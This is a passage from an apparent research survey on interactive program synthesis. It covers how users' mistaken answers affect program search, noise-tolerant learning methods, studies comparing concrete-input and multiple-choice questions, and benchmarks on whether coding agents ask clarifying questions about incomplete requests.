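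People also make mistakes when an output takes a lot of work to check. Prasad and colleagues describe an earlier system, APEL, that asked people to judge the results of database queries. Its users had difficulty even with small databases, especially when a result combined values from many rows. The difficulty depends on the size of the example, which need not grow with the program. An access policy can run to hundreds of lines, but the user only has to decide whether one person may perform one action on one document.

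Some short examples are also hard to interpret. The string "10-10-2012" might distinguish two regular expressions for dates well, but it doesn't show the user which number is the day, as "22-04-2012" does. PICK therefore also gets examples from the language model, which may distinguish the candidates less well but are easier for people to interpret.

Participants in TiCoder's study could not answer "undefined" for inputs that the program was never meant to handle, and Fakhoury and colleagues concluded that users must be able to skip a test. But people don't always use such an option when they should. One of the harder results in *CrowdOracles* could not be settled from the documentation, and people acknowledged this in only 35% of their answers.

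None of these experiments involved a large application. Testing one might require a database, several user accounts and a sequence of actions, and the expected result could be much harder to work out than for a list of four numbers. On the other hand, the participants were answering questions about other people's problems. People checking their own customer records know things about those records that a crowdworker wouldn't, and might make fewer mistakes.

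### Slips and changes of mind

All of these experiments had an answer key, so any answer that differed from it counted as an error. For example, for the input [1,2,4,6], the answer 3 counted as wrong because the description said to start from 0. A real user who had written that description carelessly might want 3.

A *slip* is an answer that doesn't match what the user wants at the time. Suppose a user wants to keep only the first copy of each value, but types [1,3,2] as the output for [3,1,3,2]. If the system asked again, they would probably correct it.

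When a user changes their mind, each answer was right when they gave it. Suppose the same user correctly types [3,1,2], then sees an example with customer records in which the last copy has the newest address. They may decide to keep the last copy instead. Their first answer is then out of date, along with any others that depended on the same choice. Repeating the latest question wouldn't reveal this, because the user would give the same new answer. The system would have to revisit the earlier questions.

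Sometimes the user has not yet decided what the program should do. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a regular expression that matches the countries of North America. The user may not have considered whether to include the Caribbean until the system shows them a Caribbean country. They then decide on the spot, so their answer can't be judged right or wrong by comparing it with an earlier intention.

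When no candidates remain, PICK can't determine whether the user made a mistake, was unsure what they wanted, or never had a good candidate to choose from. It keeps all earlier answers on the screen so the user can revise them. Participants rarely did so, but they were working from a fixed description and had little reason to change their minds. To find out how often real users change their minds, researchers would need people to bring their own tasks and answer some questions twice.

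## What a wrong answer does, and how methods tolerate it

Many of the systems described so far delete every candidate program that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer permanently removes every correct program. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm can write new programs later, but the wrong example stays in the prompt, so the new programs have to match it too.

Suppose the user wants a program that returns "true" for numbers above 700, and the candidates are the 1,000 threshold rules. The system asks about 501, and the user says "true" by mistake. This answer leaves only thresholds up to 500. The user answers the other nine questions correctly, saying "false" every time, and the system returns the program with a threshold of 500. This program is wrong on every number from 501 to 700.

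A wrong yes/no answer goes undetected during the session. The system asks only questions on which the remaining candidates disagree, so either answer leaves at least one of them. A more efficient search has fewer chances to catch a contradiction. Typed outputs are a little safer. If a user types [3,1] for the input [3,1,3,2], none of the four programs for removing duplicates fits, which shows that something is wrong.

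### Asking the same question again

If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, five answers are all correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and ten are all correct only 35%.

The obvious remedy is to ask each question three times and use the majority answer. That answer is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, so all five majority answers are right about 87% of the time. This takes fifteen answers, or about eleven on average if the system skips the third repetition when the first two answers agree.

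Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proves that repeating each question enough times and taking the majority answer works for any error rate below 50%. But longer searches need more repetitions per question, because every majority answer has to be right. He conjectures that this is true of any method based on repeating questions.

These calculations assume that repeated answers are independent, which is rarely true when they come from one person. Someone who has forgotten that a list should count from 0 will give the same wrong output three times. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from misunderstandings that recur and half from random slips. With three answers per question, the majority answer is then right on all five questions about 74% of the time, and more repetition cannot raise this above 77%. Asking different people helps only if they don't share the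 misunderstanding.

### Weighing candidates instead of deleting them

A system can instead lower the probability of the programs that contradict an answer. If answers to yes/no questions are wrong with probability ε, it multiplies each program's probability by 1 − ε if the program matches the answer and by ε if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose two candidates have prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the error rate is 10%, and the user's answer contradicts the favourite. The favourite's new probability is

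(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

Strict deletion would have reduced it to 0. Here, one later answer in its favour brings it back to 0.8, while a second answer against it instead reduces it to 0.05.

Tolerating mistakes makes it harder to learn that a user wants an unusual program. For the user who wants the product of only the odd digits, suppose the system gives that program a probability of 1% and the product of all digits 99%. The system shows the input 3526 with the output 180, and the user correctly rejects it. If the system deletes every program that conflicts with an answer, only the unusual program remains. If it instead assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, the unusual program rises only to 8%, and it takes two more such answers to reach 88%.

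A typed output can be much stronger evidence. If the user types 15 and the 10% chance of error is spread evenly over 100 wrong outputs, the probability of the unusual program rises to 90% at once, because a random slip would rarely produce 15. The even spread is optimistic, though, because people who misread a task tend to give the output of a plausible wrong program.

### What unreliable answers cost

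A yes/no answer that is always right carries at most one bit. With an error rate of ε, it carries at most

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. The table shows what this means for a search that needs ten bits, about enough to identify one of 1,000 equally likely programs.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for ten bits | Chance that ten answers are all right |
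|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 | 3% |

At a 10% error rate, the user has to answer about nineteen questions instead of ten, and even then the system can't be certain.

The formula comes from the theory of noisy communication lines. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes Horstein's version, in which a sender transmits a number one bit at a time over a line that flips some of the bits. Each bit indicates whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probabilities. In program synthesis, the user is the sender, and the matching rule is to ask the question that splits the remaining probability in half.

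Nowak proves that a method of this kind works for a much wider range of problems. It starts with N equally weighted candidates, asks about an input on which the weights for the two answers are as nearly equal as possible, and updates the weights as above, using a slightly pessimistic error rate. In the version he proves the guarantee for, the method sometimes chooses at random between two neighbouring inputs. After n questions, the chance that the top candidate is wrong is at most

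N × (1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ depends on the error rate and on how evenly inputs can split the candidates. For the 1,000 thresholds and a 10% error rate, λ can be as high as 0.1, so 94 questions guarantee 95% confidence. This is about five times the minimum in the table, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of N.

The guarantee is much weaker when each input separates only one candidate from the rest. For the 1,000 rules of the form "x equals k", λ falls to 0.0004, and reaching the same confidence takes about 25,000 questions.

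λ also depends on the error rate of the hardest question, not the average. If that rate is 40%, the theorem requires nearly 2,000 questions for the thresholds, even if the user is much more reliable elsewhere. This could easily matter in practice, since *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* notes that wrong answers and refusals to answer may become more frequent near the threshold, which is where a good search asks most of its questions.

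Nowak also considers the case where none of the candidates is right. He divides the questions into equal thirds. He uses the first third for the weighted search and the second for random inputs, and each selects one program. He uses the last third for random inputs on which these two programs disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer errors on them. With n questions in total, the kept program's expected error rate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two, which is 10 percentage points for 300 questions.

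### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Nowak's proofs assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) allows mistakes to be related. Its method makes several copies of each candidate program, one for each pattern of mistakes the user might make. In the smallest-missing-number task, each program could have one copy for a user who remembers to start from 0 and another for a user who has forgotten. Each copy predicts every answer exactly, so the system can delete copies that contradict an answer without losing the program. It stops when all the remaining copies lead to the same choice of program.

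With copies, the usual greedy rule can waste questions on finding out which mistakes the user makes. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n equally likely copies, of which n − 1 belong to one program and the last belongs to another. Each copy has one question whose answer is "yes" only if that copy is the true one. The last copy's question is enough to settle which program is right, but the greedy rule rates all n questions equally and may need about n/2 of them on average. When n is 1,000, that is about 500 questions instead of one.

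Their algorithm, EC², considers only pairs of copies from different programs. It weights each pair by the product of the two copies' probabilities and asks the question expected to remove the most weight. An answer removes a pair by ruling out at least one of its copies. The average number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely copy. With 1,000 equally likely programs and a 10% chance of one particular misunderstanding, p is 1/10,000 and the factor is about 19.

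The system needs a list of possible misunderstandings and their probabilities. Even a perfect list may not be enough to identify what the user wants, because a forgetful user who wants to start from 0 may give exactly the same answers as a careful user who wants to start from 1. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that, in general, unreliable answers can leave some chance of error even after every possible question has been asked. EC² therefore guarantees only the choice that the system would have made with all the answers.

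Golovin and colleagues tested a fast approximation of EC² on a different problem, working out which of four economic theories best describes how someone chooses between lotteries. With simulated answers, the approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain did. Three other rules did worse than random questions: the greedy rule, asking the question with the least predictable answer, and asking the question expected to improve the final choice the most. In a second simulation with less certain theories, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

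The poor result for unpredictable answers is relevant to the earlier method for choosing spreadsheet rows. That method relies on the fact that the least predictable answer is also the most informative, which is true only if the user makes no mistakes. If users would simply guess on some row, their answer is hard to predict but says nothing about the program. The system should subtract the unpredictability that would remain if it already knew the program:

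information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | program).

Eleven people also answered 30 lottery questions each. Nobody knew which theory described each person, so this part of the study couldn't measure how often the method was right.

### Finding a program that fits most of the examples

Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, start from a fixed set of examples, some of them wrong, and don't ask questions. They replace the requirement to fit every example with a *loss function*, which measures how badly a program fits. Their system then looks for the program that minimises

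loss + λ × complexity,

where λ, unrelated to Nowak's, sets how strongly to prefer simple programs. An infinite loss for any mismatch gives strict deletion. Another option is to count the mismatches. If complexity measures how unlikely a program is under the prior, counting mismatches amounts to the weighting described above: at a 10% error rate, a yes/no mismatch counts for as much as a ninefold difference in prior probability.

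For text, the loss can be the number of single-character edits needed to turn the program's output into what the user typed, with a swap of two neighbouring letters counted as one edit. Suppose a user wants surnames and types "Feynmna" for "Richard Feynman". A program that returns "Feynman" is one edit away, while a program that returns "Richard" is seven edits away. A loss that only counted mismatched outputs would score both programs the same. Because so much of a misspelt output is still right, Handa and Rinard could often recover a correct program even when every example contained an error. They count a program as correct if it matches all the original, error-free outputs, so it could still be wrong on other inputs.

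Their tests used standard text tasks with artificial errors. These errors are a fair model of typing mistakes, but counting edits helps little with misunderstandings, such as answering 3 instead of 0 for [1,2,4,6].

The right loss function depends on how the errors arise. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa and Rinard, 2021) derives the best loss function for a known source of errors and gives conditions under which more examples make a correct result more likely. *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Datasets using Abstraction Refinement Based Optimization* (2021) presents an improved search algorithm with the same guarantees.

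### When the program misreads its input

A correct answer can also eliminate the intended program if part of that program is unreliable. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that use a neural network to interpret images. In its example, a user wants a program that counts the amounts above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The ledger reads 3, 0, 6, 7, and the user correctly gives the answer as 2. If the network reads the 0 as an 8, the intended program returns 3, and a strict system eliminates it.

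Their tool, SmartLabel, uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces the network's single reading with a set of readings chosen to include the right one with high probability. If the second digit could be 0 or 8, the intended program could return 2 or 3, so SmartLabel keeps it. It can then ask the user for the output on another input or the right reading of one image. Once the user says the digit is 0, SmartLabel can delete a program that counts only 7s and 8s, because that program could have returned 2 only if the digit were an 8.

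On 112 image tasks, SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of runs, with an average of 4.9 questions. SampleSy and LearnSy, which treat the network's first reading as correct, succeeded in 65% and 58% of runs. Choosing questions by the average number of programs they would remove took 7.9 questions on average, because the network sometimes assigned high probability to wrong answers.

A simulated user answered all the questions without error. SmartLabel still deletes any program that can't produce the user's answer, so a real user's mistake could remove the intended program.

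### Skipping, checking and revising

Letting users answer "not sure" can save more questions than handling wrong answers better. Suppose a user doesn't know the answer to 20% of the questions. If they guess and half of the guesses are wrong, the error rate is 10%, and it takes about nineteen answers to gain ten bits. If they skip those questions, each question yields 0.8 bits on average, so about thirteen are enough. Strict deletion is also safe in this case, because none of the answers are wrong. But this works only when users notice that they are unsure, and in *CrowdOracles* most answers to an undecidable question did not identify it as undecidable.

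To catch mistakes that people don't notice, the system has to ask questions whose answers already follow from earlier replies. In the threshold example, the final answer of 500 depends on only two of the ten replies, "false" for 500 and "true" for 501. Asking about those two numbers again would probably expose the mistake. The system could then show the user both replies about 501 and ask which is right, without estimating an error rate.

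Handa and Rinard suggest using such conflicts more automatically, by having the system discard the examples that don't fit its best program or replace their outputs. This is risky if the user intended those outputs. An automatic correction could change 3526 → 15 to 3526 → 180 and erase the only evidence that the user wanted just the odd digits.

To let users revise an answer, a system has to keep all the answers and be able to restore the programs it deleted. Revision is especially useful when users change their minds. If three answers support keeping the first copy of each duplicate and the user now wants to keep the last, a weighted method needs three new answers just to cancel the old ones, so correcting the old answers directly would be quicker.

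Prasad and colleagues tested several of these remedies with people. Their tool, PICK, lets users answer "unsure" and revise earlier answers, and it discards a program only after two answers count against it. With a 10% error rate, this last rule alone would keep the intended program through five answers 92% of the time, compared with 59% if a single answer could eliminate it. It also keeps wrong programs longer. Every group that judged examples had all three features, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped.

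## Concrete inputs compared with questions about general behaviour

Tolerating wrong answers means asking the user more questions, so it would be better to ask questions that people answer correctly. Four studies tested different kinds of question on people. Only one directly compared concrete inputs with more general questions, and it also changed the answer format between the two.

### Answering questions or browsing programs

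FlashProg is a tool for extracting data from text files, such as the authors' names from a bibliography. The user highlights a few examples and the tool highlights the rest. Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), compared three versions:

- In the basic version, users look for mistakes themselves and highlight more examples.
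- The browsing version also describes the program in English. Users can click on part of the description and choose from up to five alternatives.
- The question version also looks for a place in the file where candidate programs give different results, and asks what to highlight there. The options might be "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The user's choice becomes a new example.

Each of 29 people extracted data from three files, using a different version each time. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 6 to 13 places per file, which they picked in advance as needing attention. Participants made fewer errors with the question version than with the basic one (p = 0.01). The evidence for the browsing version was weaker (p = 0.06), although Mayer and colleagues call both improvements significant. The two new versions did not differ significantly, and neither had a significant effect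 on completion time.

Participants preferred the questions, rating them 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for browsing. Of the 29 participants, 27 used the questions when they were available, while only 13 used the program viewer. Participants were also somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on other files. That caution was reasonable, since every question had been about the current file.

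More than 50 other people started the study but gave up. Practice may also have improved the question version's results, because 12 of the 29 participants used the basic version on their first file and the question version on their last.

None of FlashProg's questions was about general behaviour. The study supports having the system choose the input instead of leaving users to find mistakes, and it suggests that most people would rather answer a question about their own data than read a description of a program.

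### Rejecting part of a program

*Programming Not Only by Example* lets programmers respond to the code itself. Suppose a programmer wants the most common pair of neighbouring characters in a string, and the system offers a program that returns the last two characters. The programmer can give another example or ban the operation that takes characters from the end. They can also require the program to use a particular operation or begin with particular steps. The system shows the value after each step, which helps people who don't know the programming language.

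This kind of feedback can express requirements that examples cannot. A program that reverses a list twice returns the same output as one that leaves it alone, so no example can rule out the pointless reversals. The paper proves more generally that if any program equivalent to the intended one contains an operation, examples cannot eliminate that operation from the candidates.

The study divided 32 developers into three groups, who wrote short programs in Scala. Only eight of them knew the language. The table shows the median time per round and the median number of rounds.

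| Task | Examples only | Feedback on code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a histogram of numbers | 132 s, 2 rounds | 60 s, 8 rounds | 96 s, 7.5 rounds |
| Count non-empty lines | 168 s, 2 rounds | 61 s, 9.5 rounds | 66 s, 8 rounds |
| Find the most frequent word | 71 s, 4 rounds | 50 s, 15 rounds | 54 s, 8 rounds |

Feedback on code took less time per round but more rounds, and total times did not differ significantly. Developers who could use both kinds gave feedback on code about two thirds of the time. However, the group restricted to examples most often ended with a program that behaved correctly, in 28 of 33 sessions (85%) by the paper's counts, compared with 18 of 27 (67%) for code feedback alone and 24 of 32 (75%) for both.

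The long rounds in the examples group are weak evidence of how long an input question takes, because these developers had to read a wrong program, work out what was wrong with it and invent an input that exposed the mistake. A system that finds distinguishing inputs does this work for them. The paper also reports runs in which one of its authors chose the feedback as efficiently as possible. On all 14 tasks, examples alone needed no more rounds than the other methods, and often fewer. Finding the median of a list took 6 rounds with examples and 14 with code feedback. An input can therefore give the system a lot of information if a person or program chooses it well.

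### How Socrates builds a multiple-choice question

*Choose, Don't Label* presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave. One example, for a task similar to removing duplicates, asks whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record when a table has several rows for the same user.

In the paper's notation, a question is (φ, ψ₁, …, ψₖ). The condition φ describes a set of inputs, and each option ψᵢ describes a possible output. Each candidate program must satisfy exactly one ψᵢ on all the inputs that φ describes. When the user picks an option, Socrates deletes the programs that don't satisfy it.

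Let H be the set of remaining candidates and Hᵢ the ones that satisfy option i. The ideal question maximises

1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ| / |H| − λ × complexity,

where complexity measures the length of the conditions and λ sets how much length counts against a question. Without the last term, this is the minimax rule with equally likely programs. Searching for φ and the options together would take too long, so Socrates chooses φ first:

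1. For each pair of programs, it works out conditions under which their outputs always differ.
2. A solver combines these conditions into a φ that separates as many pairs as possible while staying short.
3. Socrates groups the programs by their output under φ, then merges the groups into a few options of similar size, usually three or four.
4. For each option, it finds the shortest description that fits all the programs in that group and none of the others.
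5. GPT-4o translates the question into English.

This can miss the best question overall, but choosing φ and the groups carefully still reduces the number of rounds. Socrates needed about twice as many rounds when it accepted any condition that separated two programs, and 84% more rounds when it grouped programs at random.

Suppose three programs add a column of sums to a table. One keeps every row, one drops rows with a negative number in the first column, and one drops rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a two-row table whose first column contains −1 and 0, and asks whether the result should have two rows, one row starting with 0, or one row starting with −1. The user doesn't have to calculate any sums, because all three programs calculate them the same way.

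This question is only slightly more general than a concrete input, because it leaves the second column unspecified but fixes the table's size and the values that matter. Some of Socrates's advantage may therefore come from asking about only part of the output, as Le and colleagues did with FlashSplit.

### Perfect accuracy with a perfect user

The main experiment compared Socrates with SampleSy, LearnSy and SmartLabel, three tools that ask for the output on concrete inputs. It used 157 tasks and a simulated user who always answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method found a program equivalent to the intended one.

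| Tasks | Number | Socrates | Concrete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 80 | 100 | 80.3 (SampleSy), 78.5 (LearnSy) |
| Transforming JSON, a format for nested data | 15 | 100 | 62.7 (SampleSy), 64.0 (LearnSy) |
| Editing images | 37 | 100 | 84.9 (SmartLabel) |
| Searching for images | 25 | 100 | 86.4 (SmartLabel) |

According to the paper's introduction, earlier methods failed on up to 36% of tasks. That matches LearnSy's failure rate on JSON, but SampleSy failed on slightly more, 37.3%.

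Most of these failures arose because the other tools could ask only about a fixed list of inputs, and had little to do with the kind of question. The lists averaged 75 inputs for the table tasks. When the remaining programs agreed on the whole list, the tool returned one of them at random, which could be wrong on an input outside the list. Socrates compares programs on all inputs, up to a limit on how many times a loop repeats. The method of Jha and colleagues asks about concrete inputs and is not restricted to a fixed list either, but it needs a solver that can construct the inputs, which is easy for whole numbers and very hard for photographs.

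The experiment also guaranteed that the intended program was among the candidates, and all the programs were in small special-purpose languages. Applying Socrates to another language requires a tool that can determine the conditions under which programs in that language behave differently from each other.

### How people answered

In the user study, 18 computer science students each did six tasks, half with Socrates and half with SampleSy or SmartLabel. They correctly answered 88.5% of Socrates' multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the other tools' questions about concrete inputs. This difference of 24 percentage points, reported as a relative gain of 38%, was highly statistically significant.

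Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. If each multiple-choice question had four options and students guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 88.5% would mean they knew about 85% of the answers.

The table combines these results with the average number of questions in the main experiment. The last two columns are calculated from the others, on the assumption that each answer has the same chance of being right, independent of the other answers.

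| Tasks | Right answers, choice | Right answers, concrete input | Questions, choice | Questions, concrete input | All right, choice | All right, concrete input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 4.4 | 5.1 | 75% | 48% |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 5.6 | 2.6 | 25% | 20% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 60% | 13% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 73% | 8% |

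Socrates had a perfect score with a simulated user, but because it deletes programs after a single conflicting answer, it could go wrong in between a quarter and three quarters of sessions with users like these students. On JSON, it needed more than twice as many questions as SampleSy, and the extra questions cancelled most of the benefit of more accurate answers.

The study also can't show whether people did better because the questions were more general or because they could choose from a list. For concrete inputs, students had to type whole tables or find the right objects in photographs. On tables, the largest measured benefit was speed, with students averaging 61 seconds per multiple-choice question and 99 seconds per concrete input. Differences in time on the other tasks were not significant. In TiCoder's study, people also seemed to find it easier to judge a displayed output than to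 work out the output themselves. A fairer comparison would have let students choose from several possible outputs for a concrete input, as FlashProg did.

### Clauses and outputs in database queries

*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about a database. Suppose a user types "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours". The two-hour limit might apply to both kinds of film or only to the comedies. The system has GPT-4o write 50 queries in SQL, the usual language for databases, and groups the ones that return similar results. It then finds clauses typical of each group and asks the user whether the query should contain them, starting with the clause or set of clauses with the highest information gain.

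In simulations with perfect answers, this took two to eight questions. Grouping queries by their results reduced the uncertainty in fewer questions than using information gain alone.

Twelve people who knew some SQL tried the system on five requests each. Chan and colleagues report that participants completed 84.4% of the work. This figure includes partial solutions, and the work included describing the groups of queries as well as finding the right one. Seven participants at least once couldn't find the query they originally wanted and settled for another. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether questions about clauses work better than any other kind.

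The study is more useful as evidence of how people worked. Participants could answer questions about clauses or compare the queries' outputs directly. Most relied on the questions, but two mainly chose between outputs because they knew what the result should look like and were less sure how to write the query. Another chose clauses for the simple requests but relied more on outputs when the clauses became too complex to interpret. Checking an output was easier than usual because the databases had only about five tables, each with fewer than ten rows.

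Seeing the alternatives also changed what people wanted. Four participants hadn't noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw other interpretations, and five found a query they considered more useful than the one they had intended.

### Both kinds of question on a list of duplicates

For the duplicates, a system could ask in words whether to keep the first copy, the last copy or none. It could also show the input [3,1,3,2] and let the user choose between the four candidates' outputs, [3,1,2], [1,3,2], [1,2,3] and [1,2]. The question in words omits the possibility that the user might want the result sorted.

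People can misread the general question without realising it. For example, a user cleaning a log of sensor readings might take "duplicates" to mean the same reading several times in a row. They answer "the first copy", which is correct for each run. The system then keeps the first occurrence of each value in the whole list and turns [3,1,3,2] into [3,1,2], deleting a real reading. If the user had seen [3,1,3,2], they would have rejected all four outputs because they wanted that list left unchanged.

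A concrete input can also lead the system to the wrong program. Suppose another user wants to keep the newest record for each customer, and in the example shown the newest record comes first. The user correctly chooses the output that keeps it, and the system selects a program that always keeps the first record. An open question would have let the user say "keep the newest", even if no candidate program used dates. A multiple-choice question would have helped only if it included that option or let the user reject all the options.

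A question in the style of Socrates falls between a concrete input and a question about general behaviour. It might describe any list of the form [a, b, a, c] in which b < c < a, and ask where a should be in the result. The value a is first if the program keeps first copies, second if it keeps last copies, last if it sorts, and absent if it drops repeated values. This question separates the four programs on infinitely many lists, and the user doesn't have to write out a whole result. But the user with the sensor log would answer "first", because the result they want also starts with a, and would get the wrong program. The options only have to separate the candidates from one another, so the question can fail to reveal that the right program isn't among them, which a whole output would have shown.

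A system could show both a rule and an example, such as "Keep the first copy of each value, so [3,1,3,2] becomes [3,1,2]." The user with the sensor log might notice a problem from the output, and the user with the customer records might notice one from the rule. Participants in the PleaSQLarify study found clauses easier to understand alongside an example query, but none of the four studies compared the combination with either part alone.

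### Which kind suits which task

When outputs are short and easy to recognise, as in text extraction, the evidence favours showing users a concrete input with a few outputs to choose from. FlashProg's users made fewer errors this way and liked it. For large tables, nested data and photographs, the Socrates study favours multiple-choice questions about the part of the result that matters. Feedback on code makes sense for programmers who object to a particular operation, especially when removing it wouldn't change any output, but they should still check the program on examples.

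None of this shows what to ask about a change to a large repository, a project with many files of code. A concrete input there may be a whole scenario that takes several minutes to work through. A general statement is quicker to read but may not show how the change affects other parts of the project.

An experiment could test this with real requests on which an agent's candidate changes behave differently. Researchers would present each choice in one of four ways:

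- a scenario, with the developer writing the expected result
- the same scenario, with several results to choose from
- several general rules to choose from
- the same rules, each with its result in the scenario

The first two forms differ only in whether the developer has to produce the answer, and the second and third differ mainly in how general the options are. The developers should be maintainers answering questions about their own projects, and each should see all four forms on different requests. The last three forms would include "none of these", which would be the right answer on some requests. This would show how readily people accept a plausible but wrong option. A week or two later, the maintainers would try out each version and decide which behaviour they wanted, and that decision would be the answer key. Some of the original questions could be asked again to check whether the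 maintainers had changed their minds.

The study would have to be much larger than the ones above. Reliably detecting a rise from 75% to 85% in correct answers takes about 250 independent answers for each form of question, and more if each maintainer answers many questions. Researchers should also measure how often the finished change does what the maintainer wanted, since a form that people answer more accurately could still be worse overall if it needs twice as many questions.

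## Whether coding agents ask when a request is incomplete

A coding agent has to decide whether to ask, unlike the systems in the studies of different question types, which were built to ask. It can often fill a gap in other ways. If a bug report doesn't name the faulty file, the agent can search the repository for it. If the report leaves out the error message, the agent may be able to reproduce the error by running the code. It needs the user for things it can't find out this way, such as which of two reasonable behaviours they want.

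An agent given an incomplete request can fail in three ways. It may not notice that something is missing, it may ask a question that doesn't fill the gap, or it may get the information it needs and still write the wrong code. All three lead to the same failed test, so researchers have to look at more than the final score to tell them apart.

### Removing details from real bug reports

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. They had GPT-4o replace each issue with a short summary that left out the important details, then ran agents in three settings:

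- Full: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulates the user. It has the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing, and it replies "I don't have that information" to any question these don't answer. One summary mentions a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 but omits its name. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, and the simulated user named it.

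A patch resolves an issue if it passes the project's tests. The table shows how the agents did in the Interaction setting. Its second column is calculated from the paper's separate rates for issues where the agent did or didn't learn which files to change.

| Model | Issues resolved after asking | Compared with the model's rate in the Full setting | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% of it | 4.03 |
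| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | not stated | 6.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% of it | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% of it | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% of it | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% of it | 2.61 |

The paper's text gives lower rates for two of these models, 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or the two sets come from different runs. These two models also had up to 100 steps per issue, while the others had 30.

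Every model resolved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, but significantly fewer than in the Full setting. The gain from asking, given in the abstract as "up to 74%", is the largest relative gain over the Hidden setting. With that gain, an agent that resolved 20% of issues without asking would resolve about 35%.

The comparison with the Full setting is also easy to misread. Suppose an agent resolves 25% of issues from the summaries, 40% after asking and 50% with full information. It has reached 80% of its performance with full information, but asking has closed only 60% of the gap between the summary and Full settings.

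The agents in this experiment had to ask questions, because their prompt said that the user was holding back helpful details and told them to ask for those details. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, which more often contain code, error messages or file names. Asking might therefore help less with an ordinary incomplete report.

### Agents that don't notice the gap

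When the prompt didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any, even though the summaries were meant to be too vague to solve. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would help. They gave each agent either a full issue or a summary, and one of three instructions. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows how often each agent asked a question in its first three turns under these two instructions.

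| Model | Summary, neutral | Full issue, neutral | Summary, strongest | Full issue, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models were good at distinguishing summaries from full issues, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the intermediate instruction. Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the encouragement was stronger. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so for the main experiment Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a phase in which it could write only questions.

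An agent that doesn't ask may still guess correctly. In one Hidden run, Qwen 3 Coder inferred how a program should interpret two-digit years by recalling the relevant web and operating-system standards, then wrote a correct fix. But the issues are public, so a model may have seen the solution during training.

Models have the same trouble with short, self-contained problems. In ClarifyCodeBench, editors deleted one to three details from each task, 1.65 on average. Fang and colleagues told models to ask a question if they found an ambiguity and otherwise to write the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Letting Claude reason for longer before replying reduced its average slightly, to 0.24.

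Fang and colleagues score the questions from 0 to 1, with more credit for asking about missing details early. The scoring is lenient, because a model that asks about one of three missing details and then stops can score 1. Even so, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 0.30.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also struggle to judge when to ask. Scale AI reports that agents on its benchmark, *HiL Bench*, solved 80–90% of tasks within three attempts when they had full information. When some information was missing and they had a tool for asking a human, even the best solved about 30%. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scale AI attributes many of the failures to agents not recognising that they needed information only a person could provide.

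The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects how often an agent asks. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, agents asked for clarification at average rates of 26.6% with the NullClaw harness and 8.5% to 10.7% with the others.

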